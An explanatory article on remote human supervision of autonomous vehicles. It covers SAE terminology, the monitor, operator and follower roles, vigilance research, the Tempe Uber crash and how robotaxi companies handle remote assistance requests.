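# Remote Human Supervision of Autonomous Vehicles: Monitor, Instructing Operator and On-Site Follower

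## The three roles and the words used for them

Remote human supervision of autonomous vehicles is the work people do to keep driverless cars, shuttles and lorries safe and moving. They do most of it from a control room over a mobile network, and some of it on the road near the vehicle. A fleet can divide the work among a remote monitor, who watches data from the vehicles; an instructing operator, who can advise a vehicle or order that a human take control of it; and an on-site follower, who travels behind the vehicle and can act at the scene. These roles are categories for analysing the work, and companies merge them, leave some out and use their own names for them.

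### What the vehicle does without help

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives the vehicle without a human driver. Most of the related vocabulary comes from *J3016* (2021), in which the engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. *J3016* uses "driving" to mean the real-time work of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The term does not cover choosing the destination or departure time.

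The ADS does this work through a chain of software modules, which *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) groups into three stages. At the Sense stage the software locates the vehicle, recognises the objects around it and predicts where they will move. At the Plan stage it picks a behaviour, such as waiting or overtaking, then a collision-free path, then a speed for each part of that path. At the Act stage a controller turns the plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

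Every ADS below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its engineers designed it for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. The fallback is the required response when a component fails or the vehicle is about to leave its ODD. At Level 3 a human must be ready to perform the fallback, while at Level 4, the level that matters most for driverless fleets, the ADS must be able to perform it alone.

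Fallback at Level 4 ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that the vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot continue. In SAE International's illustration, a city vehicle with a fault switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help. It may also stop in its lane. A minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe, as Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that this fallback was unsafe under their assumptions.

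A Level 4 vehicle can, by definition, deal with trouble by stopping, but it may need human help to start again. Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) note in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation* that such vehicles meet many traffic situations they cannot cope with, including bad weather. A stopped vehicle may have passengers in it and a queue behind it, and a police officer may want to speak to somebody. People also have to check that vehicles are fit for service, answer customers and deal with breakdowns.

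A vehicle that can get human help still needs its own fallback. Brettin and colleagues describe a vehicle that reaches roadworks outside its ODD and sends a request to a remote operator, who guides it through and then hands control back to the ADS. If the connection degrades halfway, the operator can no longer control the vehicle properly, and the ADS may also be unable to stop it safely because it was not designed for those conditions. The vehicle might hit a construction worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it. They propose permitting remote operation only where the vehicle can still bring itself to an adequate minimal risk condition, if necessary with a separate system built solely for that purpose.

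### Advising a vehicle and driving it

SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person sends information or advice to a vehicle when its automated driving system (ADS) cannot manage a situation, but the ADS continues to drive. In remote driving, a person who is not seated at the vehicle's own controls steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

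For example, a driverless car may stop behind a delivery lorry parked in a narrow street, where the only way past crosses the centre line. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the lorry's driver is unloading boxes and the lorry will not move soon, so the assistant draws a path around it on a screen. The ADS checks the path, waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic and steers along it. If a cyclist appears from in front of the lorry, the ADS brakes.

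A remote driver faced with the same lorry turns a steering wheel in the control room, and the car's wheels turn. The remote driver is now responsible for the cyclist, but sees the cyclist slightly late because of latency. Latency is the delay between an event at the vehicle and its appearance to the remote person, or between a command and its arrival. An assistant who has just drawn a path can usually tolerate a short delay, but a driver cannot while overtaking.

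A person in the control room could also send another car for the passenger. That is the job of the dispatcher, which SAE International treats as a separate role. A dispatcher places vehicles into driverless service by engaging the ADS. Decisions about destinations and departure times count as dispatch, even when the person who makes them also provides remote assistance.

The lorry example is simpler than real streets. If crossing the centre line takes the car outside its ODD, nobody can rely on the ADS to brake for the cyclist. Shi and colleagues hold that an assistant must watch continuously until the vehicle is through if the assistant's input leads it somewhere the ADS would not have gone by itself, or leads it to disregard an object it had detected. A remote assistant therefore cannot always click once and move on to the next vehicle.

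The equipment also doesn't determine whether a person is driving or assisting. Shi and colleagues describe a vehicle that has stopped for a dark patch on the road, which may be a shadow or an obstacle. A person at a remote steering wheel continues straight over it. If the vehicle's software uses this input only as evidence that the patch is harmless, and then plans and drives for itself, the person has assisted rather than driven, even though they used a wheel and pedals.

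### One word, several jobs

Outside the standards, terms are used inconsistently, "teleoperation" most of all. SAE International avoids the word because the literature does not define it consistently. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to a 1989 article by Thomas Sheridan, who observed that "teleoperation" usually meant direct and continuous human control but could also cover a robot that a person merely supervised. In the paper's 2021 survey of companies, Baidu used the word for direct driving over a 5G network, while Ottopia, which sells remote-operation services, used it both for driving and for choosing among suggested paths.

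"Remote operator" is also used inconsistently. For Einride, a freight company, it meant someone who takes control from a remote driving station. Bosch used it for a person who might either guide or drive. Bogdoll and colleagues apply it to everyone at the remote end, including a person who only watches. Other firms avoided the term. Waymo's "fleet response specialists", Aurora's "teleassist specialists" and Nissan's "mobility manager" all gave roughly the same kind of help. A job title is therefore poor evidence of what its holder can do to a vehicle. In the following sections, "remote driving" and "remote assistance" keep their SAE meanings, and a takeover is the transfer of driving from the ADS to a human, whether remote or on site.

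### Two ways of sorting the same work

Bogdoll and colleagues tried to organise the terms with a scale from 0 to 5, which is separate from SAE's levels of automation. The scale rises with the intelligence the vehicle needs. At 0, a person watches but has no channel to the vehicle. At 5, the ADS works out the options and the person only authorises one.

Five years later Shi and colleagues proposed a simpler test, based on where in the vehicle the human input goes. Input that the vehicle processes only at the Sense or Plan stage is remote assistance, and input that reaches the Act stage is remote driving. The two schemes apply to the parked lorry as follows.

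| Level in Bogdoll and colleagues | What the person does about the lorry | Place in Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0, remote monitoring | Sees that the car has stopped; can send it nothing | No category of its own |
| 1, remote driving | Steers and brakes the car | Act |
| 2, remote driving with support | Steers and brakes; the vehicle can correct inputs to avoid a collision | Act |
| 3, remote assistance | Tells the ADS that the lorry is parked, not queuing | Sense |
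| 4, remote assistance | Sends waypoints that lead around the lorry | Plan |
| 5, remote assistance | Approves the ADS's own suggestion to pass | Plan |

The two largely agree on driving and assistance. Bogdoll and colleagues proposed a new taxonomy in 2021 partly because they saw a gap in SAE's definition of remote assistance. Under that definition the ADS must do all the driving, which includes recognising objects, so strictly a remote assistant could not tell the vehicle what an object is. Yet SAE International gives the example of an assistant who sees that an obstacle is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The example fits the definition if we say that the vehicle receives an instruction and not a label, but this is a thin distinction to base a category on. Shi and colleagues avoid the difficulty by counting help at the Sense stage as assistance.

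Bogdoll and colleagues treat monitoring as a separate level and the basis of all the others. Shi and colleagues treat it as a component of assistance and of driving, arguing that a person can monitor effectively only with a defined objective, knowing what to detect and react to. Their point about attention is fair, but it is less helpful for describing a control room in which one employee watches and another acts.

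An order to stop is even harder to classify, because the same command can count as remote control in one paper and remote assistance in another. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) puts it under "remote intervention", a category drawn from earlier literature that covers bringing a vehicle to a safe halt, releasing it to continue, switching it off and sounding its horn. The paper classes remote intervention as a form of remote control, alongside remote driving. Shi and colleagues, including Wolf, give the deactivation of a defective vehicle as an example of remote assistance.

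### The three roles

A remote monitor is a person elsewhere who watches vehicle data and can raise an alarm, and in some designs order a stop, but does not direct the driving. The role is at level 0 of the 2021 taxonomy unless the monitor can stop a vehicle, which puts it above level 0. The closest role in Wolf and colleagues is the "fleet manager", who watches many vehicles for abnormalities and passes driving problems to someone else, but also plans routes and schedules. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) simulated a role closer to pure monitoring. Participants watched forward-facing video from several vehicles, with a timer for each stationary one and a short message giving its reason for stopping, and could only assign a stuck vehicle to a separate operator. A safety monitor, by contrast, is an employee inside the vehicle who can intervene there.

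The instructing operator can advise the vehicle or order a takeover. The advice is remote assistance, which corresponds to levels 3 to 5 in the 2021 scheme and to Sense or Plan in the 2026 scheme. Neither scheme covers the takeover order, because both classify what a person sends to the vehicle and this order goes to another person. An instructing operator who starts to steer becomes a remote driver while steering. Wolf and colleagues use the single term "remote operator" for someone who does both activities and handles one vehicle at a time.

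Neither taxonomy has a category for the on-site follower, the person in what the trade calls a chase car. A follower who takes over in the driver's seat is an ordinary driver in SAE's terms. One who steers with a handheld controller from the kerb is a remote driver, since SAE allows a remote driver to be within sight of the vehicle or even inside it. A German working group on teleoperation, whose definitions Shi and colleagues review, requires that the remote person have no direct view of the vehicle, which would exclude this follower. The "field operator" in Wolf and colleagues steps in when remote help has failed, and either drives the vehicle by hand until the ADS can resume or removes it. This role is closer to that of an incident technician, whom the company sends to a vehicle after it has stopped or crashed, than to that of someone who has been following it all along.

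| | Remote monitor | Instructing operator | On-site follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees | Video and status data from several vehicles | Video, vehicle data and maps for the vehicle in difficulty | The vehicle and the street around it, directly |
| May order | An alarm or a transfer to an operator; in some designs a stop | A path, a manoeuvre or permission to proceed; a takeover by a human | Acts at the scene, including by taking the wheel where the company permits it |
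| Attention | Continuous | On call, then wholly on one vehicle | Continuous while following |
| Speed of action | Quick to raise an alarm, but somebody else must then solve the problem | Slower, because the operator must first understand the scene | Sees without network delay, but must reach the vehicle to drive it by hand |
| Vehicles covered | Several; Bogg and Birrell tested 3, 5, 7 and 9 | Many on call, one at a time in Wolf and colleagues | Normally one |

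The row on speed is an inference from what each person has to do before acting, and no measured comparison of the three roles supports it. The figures from Bogg and Birrell are the fleet sizes they chose to test with people who only had to monitor, so they don't establish safe limits. The supervision ratio is the number of vehicles in service for each remote person on duty. It differs from the number a person is watching or helping at once, since an operator on call may have dozens of vehicles in service and be helping only one.

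The row on attention uses SAE International's distinction between monitoring and receptivity. A receptive person can respond to a fire alarm without having watched it. An instructing operator on call has to be receptive, ready to respond when a request arrives, whereas a remote monitor has to notice things that may not trigger an alarm. Both then need situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the vehicle, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The monitor already has some, though only a little for each of several vehicles, while the operator starts with almost none.

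No standard appears to prescribe this three-way division. SAE International defines drivers, assistants and dispatchers, but not followers. The British guide BSI Flex 1887 focuses on remote operators who can assist or take over the driving, according to BSI's description of its scope. The newest industry document, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), covers the training and qualification of remote assistants.

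One person may also hold two of the roles. SAE International allows a remote assistant to perform other fleet duties. Wolf and colleagues think a combined fleet manager and remote operator is most plausible where there are only a few vehicles, but they are still wary of the idea. They cite an argument by Dix and colleagues that nobody can support one vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at the same time, because building situation awareness takes too much attention. They are also unsure whether someone who has been watching the entire fleet would know enough about one vehicle to order it to stop, even though that order needs no long interaction.

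## The remote monitor who watches sensors

A remote monitor can give very few orders, and the job is mainly to notice problems. How well this works depends on the data that reach the control room and on how long a person can keep watching traffic in which almost nothing goes wrong.

### From the vehicle's sensors to a stop order

An ADS collects far more data than a person could use, so the vehicle usually sends only part of it. The most important part is video. *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021), a study by the British transport research company TRL, found video in the vast majority of the remote systems it reviewed, commonly from one camera facing forward, two facing sideways and one at the rear. Video is also the hardest data to send, because one full high-definition stream needs about 8 megabits a second and TRL put the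 average speed of ordinary 4G at about 10. A monitor may therefore get fewer camera views, or a coarser picture, than the vehicle could provide.

Position, speed and fault codes use little bandwidth and usually appear on a map and a status panel. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, uses less bandwidth than extra cameras, but people find its images hard to read without training. Some displays also show the ADS's planned path, which may be the most useful item because the monitor can compare it with the street.

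Suppose a car approaches a junction where a police officer is holding up a hand to stop the traffic. The car's speed is normal, the status panel shows no faults, and the planned path runs straight across the junction. The monitor needs all three parts of situation awareness, which here means seeing the officer, understanding the gesture and realising that the car will be in the junction within seconds. A panel that shows no faults doesn't help with any of these.

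The monitor can then pass the vehicle to an instructing operator, speak to passengers or police over the vehicle's audio link or, in some designs, order a stop. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues interviewed 17 people, most of them in Britain, who disagreed about how much control a remote supervisor should have. Some would allow only a safe stop, while others would allow full control. They also disagreed about whether the vehicle's own safety system should filter the supervisor's commands.

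A stop order can do little about a collision that is already developing. At 30 miles an hour a car travels about 13 metres every second, and it starts to brake only after the picture has reached the monitor, the monitor has reacted and the command has travelled back. Parr, Harvey and colleagues (2024) analysed the tasks of remote operators in different scenarios and doubt that a remote person could understand a collision quickly enough to make a meaningful difference, even in the first moments after it. A stop order is better suited to problems that develop more slowly, such as a car driving with a door open or heading for a flooded underpass.

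### Watching for trouble and waiting for an alarm

In continuous watching, a person watches the feed constantly and has to detect trouble unprompted. In event-driven monitoring, the person looks when software raises an alarm. Interviewees in a study by Kalaiyarasan and colleagues described both. Their "remote supervisor" assesses risk throughout the journey, does nothing else during it and can make safety-critical decisions. Their "remote manager" works through an ordered list of notifications from the vehicles and makes no safety-critical decisions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says its remote agents do not passively watch live feeds.

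Event-driven monitoring demands much less attention, but it only works if software recognises the problem. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes how software trained on images without disabled pedestrians may learn that pedestrians walk on legs, and so fail to recognise a person in a wheelchair. The car could then classify the wheelchair as street furniture and drive on. If its software registers no uncertainty, no alarm reaches the control room, and a monitor who is waiting for a notification will not be looking at the car.

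Researchers call a fault that triggers no warning a silent failure. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* describes itself as the first structured examination of how people detect such failures and steer to recover from them, after earlier work that covered only a few scenarios. Its participants were drivers in a simulator. A remote monitor looking at one of several small pictures is surely worse placed than these drivers to notice a car drifting out of its lane, though nobody seems to have measured the difference.

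A control room can narrow this gap with alarms that do not depend on the vehicle's own assessment. Bogg and Birrell gave their participants timers that worked this way. A vehicle that has stood still for several minutes deserves a look whatever its software has concluded. But these timers react only after a vehicle has stopped, so they would not warn the monitor about a car that is still moving normally as it is about to hit the wheelchair user.

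Too many false alarms cause another problem, because the monitor gets used to dismissing them. In Move_UK, a British trial that Mutzenich and colleagues cite, a test vehicle mistook a cloud of exhaust smoke for a solid object and stopped. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues list "habitual clearance" among the difficulties of supervising automated construction vehicles. They describe a supervisor who clears so many false positives that they lose confidence in the alarms, stop paying attention and eventually clear a real danger.

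A person who responds to an alarm also starts with no knowledge of the scene. Mutzenich and colleagues report field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles on rough terrain, in which remote operators needed about 29 seconds to grasp the situation when the vehicle's request included a reason, and 162 seconds on average when it did not. The figures may not apply to city streets, but a more than fivefold difference is a good reason to design alarms that specify a cause. The longer delay is also a problem for event-driven designs, because the software is least able to explain the strangest situations.

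A monitor who has been watching all along avoids most of this delay and could, in principle, catch a silent failure, but watching continuously is difficult.

### The vigilance decrement

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment prompted by wartime radar operators, who missed more signals as their watch went on. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small steps, one each second. Twelve times in every half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about one in six of the double jumps in the first half hour and about one in four after that.

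This decline is called the vigilance decrement. As time passes, people become less likely to detect an infrequent signal and respond to it properly. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving, puts most of the fall in the first 15 minutes, with performance levelling off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, which deals with air traffic controllers, cites a 15% drop in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. These losses are moderate, but a monitor who misses one dangerous event in four is a poor final safeguard.

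Remote monitoring has most of the features that make the vigilance decrement worse. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists long periods on the task, too little stimulation, rare critical events and displays that are hard to use. Critical events become even rarer as the technology improves and the fleet makes fewer mistakes. Monitors also don't know what form the next problem will take or which screen it will appear on, whereas Mackworth's observers knew exactly what a double jump looked like.

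The closest evidence on remote work is a 2013 experiment by Cummings and colleagues, which Kalaiyarasan and colleagues summarise. Participants did a remote-operation task for four hours and were distracted for almost half of that time. Boredom does more than slow people's reactions. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how people who passively supervise reliable automation lose the ability to predict what it will do. When it fails, they may struggle to understand the cause and choose the right response.

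The psychologist Peter Hancock disputes the standard account. He argues that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where people are made to stare at a clock, a task they would never choose. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* takes the objection seriously but answers that similar declines occur in realistic studies of automated driving, as well as in surveillance and military monitoring. This reply is convincing but doesn't fully settle the matter for control rooms. Hancock's argument suggests that the design of the job causes part of the problem, and an employer can change the job. A monitor who occasionally has something real to do may stay more attentive than someone watching Mackworth's clock.

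### The crash in Tempe

One night in March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The ADS was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel as the safety monitor, with a clear duty to watch the road and take over if necessary.

According to Mutzenich and colleagues, the system took six seconds to recognise a pedestrian with a bicycle because she did not match its expected patterns for either pedestrians or cyclists. It determined that emergency braking was necessary only 1.3 seconds before the collision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reported that Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied on the employee to act. Uber had not designed the system to alert the employee.

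The safeguard therefore depended on one operator paying attention without being prompted, and she was looking at her phone. In its 2019 final report, the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators ineffectively and for not adequately addressing automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two employees to one.

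An alarm might have prevented the crash if someone had already been at the wheel, because six seconds is long enough to look up and brake. It is too short for a remote person who has not been watching, since operators in the off-road trials needed 29 seconds even with the cause stated. Event-driven monitoring therefore could not have prevented this crash. A remote monitor who was already watching the right feed might have prevented it, but would have depended on the same kind of sustained attention that failed inside the car.

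### What the screen leaves out

Even an attentive monitor perceives less than someone in the vehicle. A driver feels braking and cornering through the inner ear and the body. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues reproduce a table of the senses that drivers use, in which perceiving acceleration does not depend on vision at all. A remote monitor must infer hard braking from the picture.

Depth is also harder to judge. When a driver moves, nearby objects shift across the view faster than distant ones, an effect called motion parallax. Mutzenich and colleagues point out that a forward camera view conveys less of this effect, and that poorer image quality removes further depth cues. Any sound the vehicle sends competes with control-room noise. In the systems TRL reviewed, the audio link let staff talk to passengers or emergency services, but TRL found no case where it helped a remote controller understand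 the traffic. A monitor might therefore miss a horn or a shout that anyone on the street would notice.

How much a monitor sees to the sides of the vehicle depends on cost. One remote-driving workstation that TRL described used eight cameras, five of them facing forward, to give a view of at least 180 degrees with mirrors added. A fleet is unlikely to send all of that to someone who is only monitoring. A monitor who gets a single forward view can't see a cyclist coming up beside the vehicle.

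Engineers can replace some of these cues. In a 2015 experiment by Chen, which Kalaiyarasan and colleagues also review, artificial motor sound, visual blur and a vibrating seat together improved how well people perceived speed. The sound of other traffic was still missing. It is hard to see how this would work for somebody watching five vehicles, because the seat can imitate only one of them.

Distance may also reduce the sense of urgency. Several of TRL's interviewees worried that a person who cannot be hurt in the crash would feel the danger less. This is plausible, but TRL did not measure it.

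Mutzenich and colleagues acknowledge that a remote person may know more than a driver in some respects. The vehicle's sensors can detect things that a human eye would miss, and the control room can share information from the rest of the fleet, such as a road closure. A good display could therefore make up for part of the loss, but the monitor would still need time to understand the scene. In an experiment they cite, people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the other cars. They needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge relative speeds. A monitor who looks at each feed for five seconds would probably get the gist of the scene but have little idea what the other vehicles were about to do. This directly affects how many vehicles one person can supervise.

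Measuring what a monitor has understood is difficult because a direct question can give away what matters. In a second study, *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021), ten people watched eight driving videos from four types of road. When each video stopped, they described in their own words what was happening and what could happen next. This method shows which features of a scene people notice without prompting, which is close to the monitor's job. With ten participants, it can supply categories for later research but not reliable error rates.

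### Moving the test crew out of the vehicle

TRL did its study for Project Endeavour, a British programme to speed up the introduction of automated vehicle services. At the time, trial vehicles in the UK normally carried two employees, and the researchers wanted to know which parts of the employees' work someone could do remotely. They relied on a literature review and the 17 interviews, so the results are informed judgements about remote work, not measurements of it.

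The safety driver watched the road and took the wheel when necessary. The test assistant watched the software on a display, logged data and told the driver about anomalies, but was not supposed to drive. Either could press the emergency stop. In the project's summary report, Kalaiyarasan and colleagues then divided the work between two possible remote roles, an assistant who helps vehicles and passengers and a controller who can intervene directly.

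| Task | Safety driver | Test assistant | Suggested remote post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the vehicle at all times, ready to intervene | Yes | Yes | Controller |
| Take over the driving | Yes | No | Controller |
| Press the emergency stop | Yes | Yes | Controller |
| Watch the software and system performance | No | Yes | Assistant |
| Log data and do minor debugging | No | Yes | Assistant |
| Look after passengers | Yes | Yes | Assistant |
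| Repair the vehicle | Yes | Yes | Neither |

The division splits the remote monitor's job between a person who reads the system data and need not stay constantly alert, and a person who must stay alert and is also expected to drive. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues expected monitoring to fill much of a remote operator's time, but thought the same person would also be able to assist or drive. Combining the roles avoids the delay of a handover because the monitor can intervene directly, but it requires a qualified remote driver at every monitoring post.

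Most of the discussion in the interviews favoured moving the test assistant out of the vehicle first. The assistant's tasks are less urgent and therefore less sensitive to network trouble, and one interviewee thought the assistant would face fewer distractions away from the passengers. Another objected that removing the safety driver saves more money, because each vehicle needs its own safety driver, whereas one test assistant could cover several vehicles. The interviews also raised the problem that remote monitoring loses much of its value without constant contact with the vehicle, since nobody can act promptly on what it reveals. But an assistant who must follow events in real time faces the same network problems that make the safety driver hard to remove.

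TRL therefore suggested that early trials of remote operation should keep somebody in the vehicle, or nearby with a direct view of it, who could take control or stop it at any time. The evidence on distance supports this caution. Mutzenich and colleagues report that British guidance of the period asked for a remote operator to have the same situation awareness and response time as a safety driver in the vehicle. No research at the time suggested that an ordinary video link could make this possible.

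### Keeping a monitor alert

If most of the decline comes within the first 15 minutes, cutting a shift from four hours to two leaves most of the problem in place. Monitors would have to rotate very often to limit it, and each new monitor would have to get to know the scenes again. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues recommend developing guidelines on working hours for each kind of remote operation but propose no limit. There seems to be no published test of shift length with people who monitor road vehicles, so any figure a company chooses is an extrapolation from other work.

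More evidence supports better alerts, although it is weaker than it first appears. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people supervise a simulated car and a simulated drone. In the car task, after about ten seconds of uneventful driving, up to three other vehicles converged on the car from different directions. Participants monitored this through screens, a vibrating vest, or both. For the car, the vest vibrated only on the wearer's back, at one of eight places, each representing a direction. Participants then reported the hazards and rated their own situation awareness and workload.

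People rated their awareness higher with the vest alone, when the screens were off and they could see nothing, than with the screens alone. The average scores in the car task were 23.7 with the vest and 21.3 with the screens, and the vest's advantage was statistically significant across the two tasks. A good explanation is that the questionnaire measures confidence. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found it more closely related to confidence than to accurate knowledge, and their analysis covers the ratings, not whether people located the hazards correctly. On the part of the questionnaire about understanding, scores were significantly higher than with the screens alone only when people had both the vest and the screens.

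Wang and colleagues also conclude that the vest did not increase workload. They found no significant increase, but they calculated that the statistical power of that comparison was below 0.4, so the study could easily have missed one. Because a one-second sound announced every hazard, a designer can learn something from the experiment about how to present an alarm to a person who is already paying attention, but nothing about whether a bored monitor would notice trouble unprompted.

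Some of the people Kalaiyarasan and colleagues interviewed recommended putting fake hazards on the screen to check whether the operator responds, as aviation and rail already do. The vigilance decrement is strongest when signals are rare, and fake hazards make them less rare. They also let the company continuously measure how many events each monitor misses. However, monitors could learn to assume that a strange event is probably a test. The report includes no trial of the method with vehicle monitors, though a control room could run one cheaply.

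Another approach is to measure attention directly. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* tested automation that adjusts itself when electrical signals from a controller's brain indicate falling vigilance. The average vigilance score rose from 0.42 to 0.51. Because the same kind of brain signal was used to trigger the automation and to calculate the score, the increase does not establish that controllers detected more problems. Interviewees in Kalaiyarasan and colleagues' report suggested using heart rate and eye tracking for a similar purpose, but the report cautions that such measures can be invasive.

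The simplest measure is to tell monitors what to look for. In a 2019 study by White and colleagues, which the TRL report reviews, drivers told to search for hazards while taking over from an automated car made significantly more safety checks. A control room could give its monitors a similar instruction after a quiet spell. But those drivers were at the wheel and about to take control, and a monitor in the third hour of an uneventful shift has much less reason to comply.

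## The operator who instructs the vehicle or orders a takeover

An instructing operator usually learns of trouble when the vehicle sends a request. Companies say that their vehicles will not follow an unsafe answer, but in January 2026 a driverless taxi in Austin, Texas, accepted a wrong answer and drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

### One request from start to finish

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistants work. Their replies describe the job in some detail, but the companies' own statements are the only evidence for most of it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told him that its specialists respond to requests from a truck and cannot drive it.

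In an example adapted from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a driverless taxi comes to roadworks where the cones could be closing either of two lanes, and the ADS sends a question about which lane is closed. Waymo wrote in its letter to the senator that the ADS may send a question as an extra precaution even when it could confidently proceed. Motional, another robotaxi company, says that its vehicles come to a safe stop and then send a proposed plan with the request.

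Software then assigns the request to a person. At Waymo, that person must be an available agent with a certificate for that type of request, and each agent's account gives access only to the tools they have qualified to use. Tesla's operators watch a queue and cannot connect to a car until the software assigns it to them. Zoox tracks how busy its operators are, and if they are too busy, it can call in more operators or reduce the number of taxis in service.

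The agent now has to understand the roadworks. Waymo shows its agents live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. They can also rewind the video to see what happened before they joined, such as a worker waving the car forward and then turning away. Zoox's operators can also hear audio from the vehicle's microphones and see the vehicle's planned next move.

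According to Waymo, the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", which is faster than the 29 seconds in the off-road trials described earlier. The difference is plausible because a question about one row of cones is much narrower than a request to take charge of a vehicle. An agent can also answer such a narrow question while knowing very little else about the street. Waymo scores its agents on handling time and correctness, and Motional also times its agents, but neither company has published data on whether faster answers are less accurate.

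The ADS keeps working on the problem while the agent is looking at it, and Waymo says that its ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how much a fleet depends on people, and the number of replies that changed what a vehicle did would be a better one. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators intervene, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Motional did say that unusual static obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now cause about 6%, but it did not give the total number of interactions.

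Once the reply arrives, the ADS compares it with current conditions. In one Waymo example, an agent suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path. When the road cleared, the car reversed to make space, the agent proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so. A Waymo car may also stop despite the agent's advice if the ADS determines that stopping is safest.

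If nobody replies, the vehicle has to operate without human help. Aurora says its lorry would then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

After an agent has advised a Waymo car and the car has moved on, the agent returns to a general pool to wait for the next request. This is efficient, but Shi and colleagues hold that an assistant must keep watching when the assistant's input leads a vehicle to disregard something it had detected.

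### Six forms of instruction

An operator's instructions range from a one-word answer to an order that takes all driving away from the ADS. The table lists them in rough order of authority.

| Instruction | Example | What the ADS still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | The cones close the left lane | Whether to use the answer; the path, speed and timing |
| Confirming an object | The obstacle is only exhaust smoke | The path and speed; how to respond to everything else it detects |
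| Choosing a path | The second of three suggested paths | Which paths to offer; whether the chosen one is still clear; steering and speed |
| Drawing waypoints | Points that lead around a parked lorry | Whether it can drive through the points; the exact path between them; speed and braking |
| Approving a manoeuvre | Permission to cross a solid centre line | When to start, how to carry it out and whether to abandon it |
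| Ordering a takeover | An employee goes to the car and drives it away | How to keep the vehicle safe until the person has control, and then nothing |

The boundaries are not strict in practice. Waymo's agents can ask for a particular lane, propose a complete path, or influence the path indirectly by marking a lane as closed. On one narrow, blocked street, an agent guided a Waymo car to use a private driveway, where it would not normally go, so that a truck could get through.

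Approval comes after waypoints in the table because it can release a vehicle from its usual limits, even though it may take only one click. May Mobility's agents, for example, can approve choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Motional's agents can approve the vehicle's plan or suggest a different one, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a crowded pick-up area. In both systems, the ADS still has to check whether it can carry out the manoeuvre safely at that moment.

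Unlike the other instructions, a takeover order requires a person who can carry it out. Waymo may send roadside staff to retrieve a car manually, and Motional may send field staff when remote help fails. Tesla also lets its operators drive a car remotely at low speed as a last resort.

### Waymo's Event Response Team

Waymo gives its most complex requests to its Event Response Team, a group of its most experienced agents, all based in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) presents the team as part of remote assistance, so its members instruct vehicles but do not drive them.

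In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student who was on foot, then stopped in its lane. The student reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The agent did not help the car try to avoid the collision, and Waymo says remote assistance is not designed for that purpose.

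The team also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo told the senator in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

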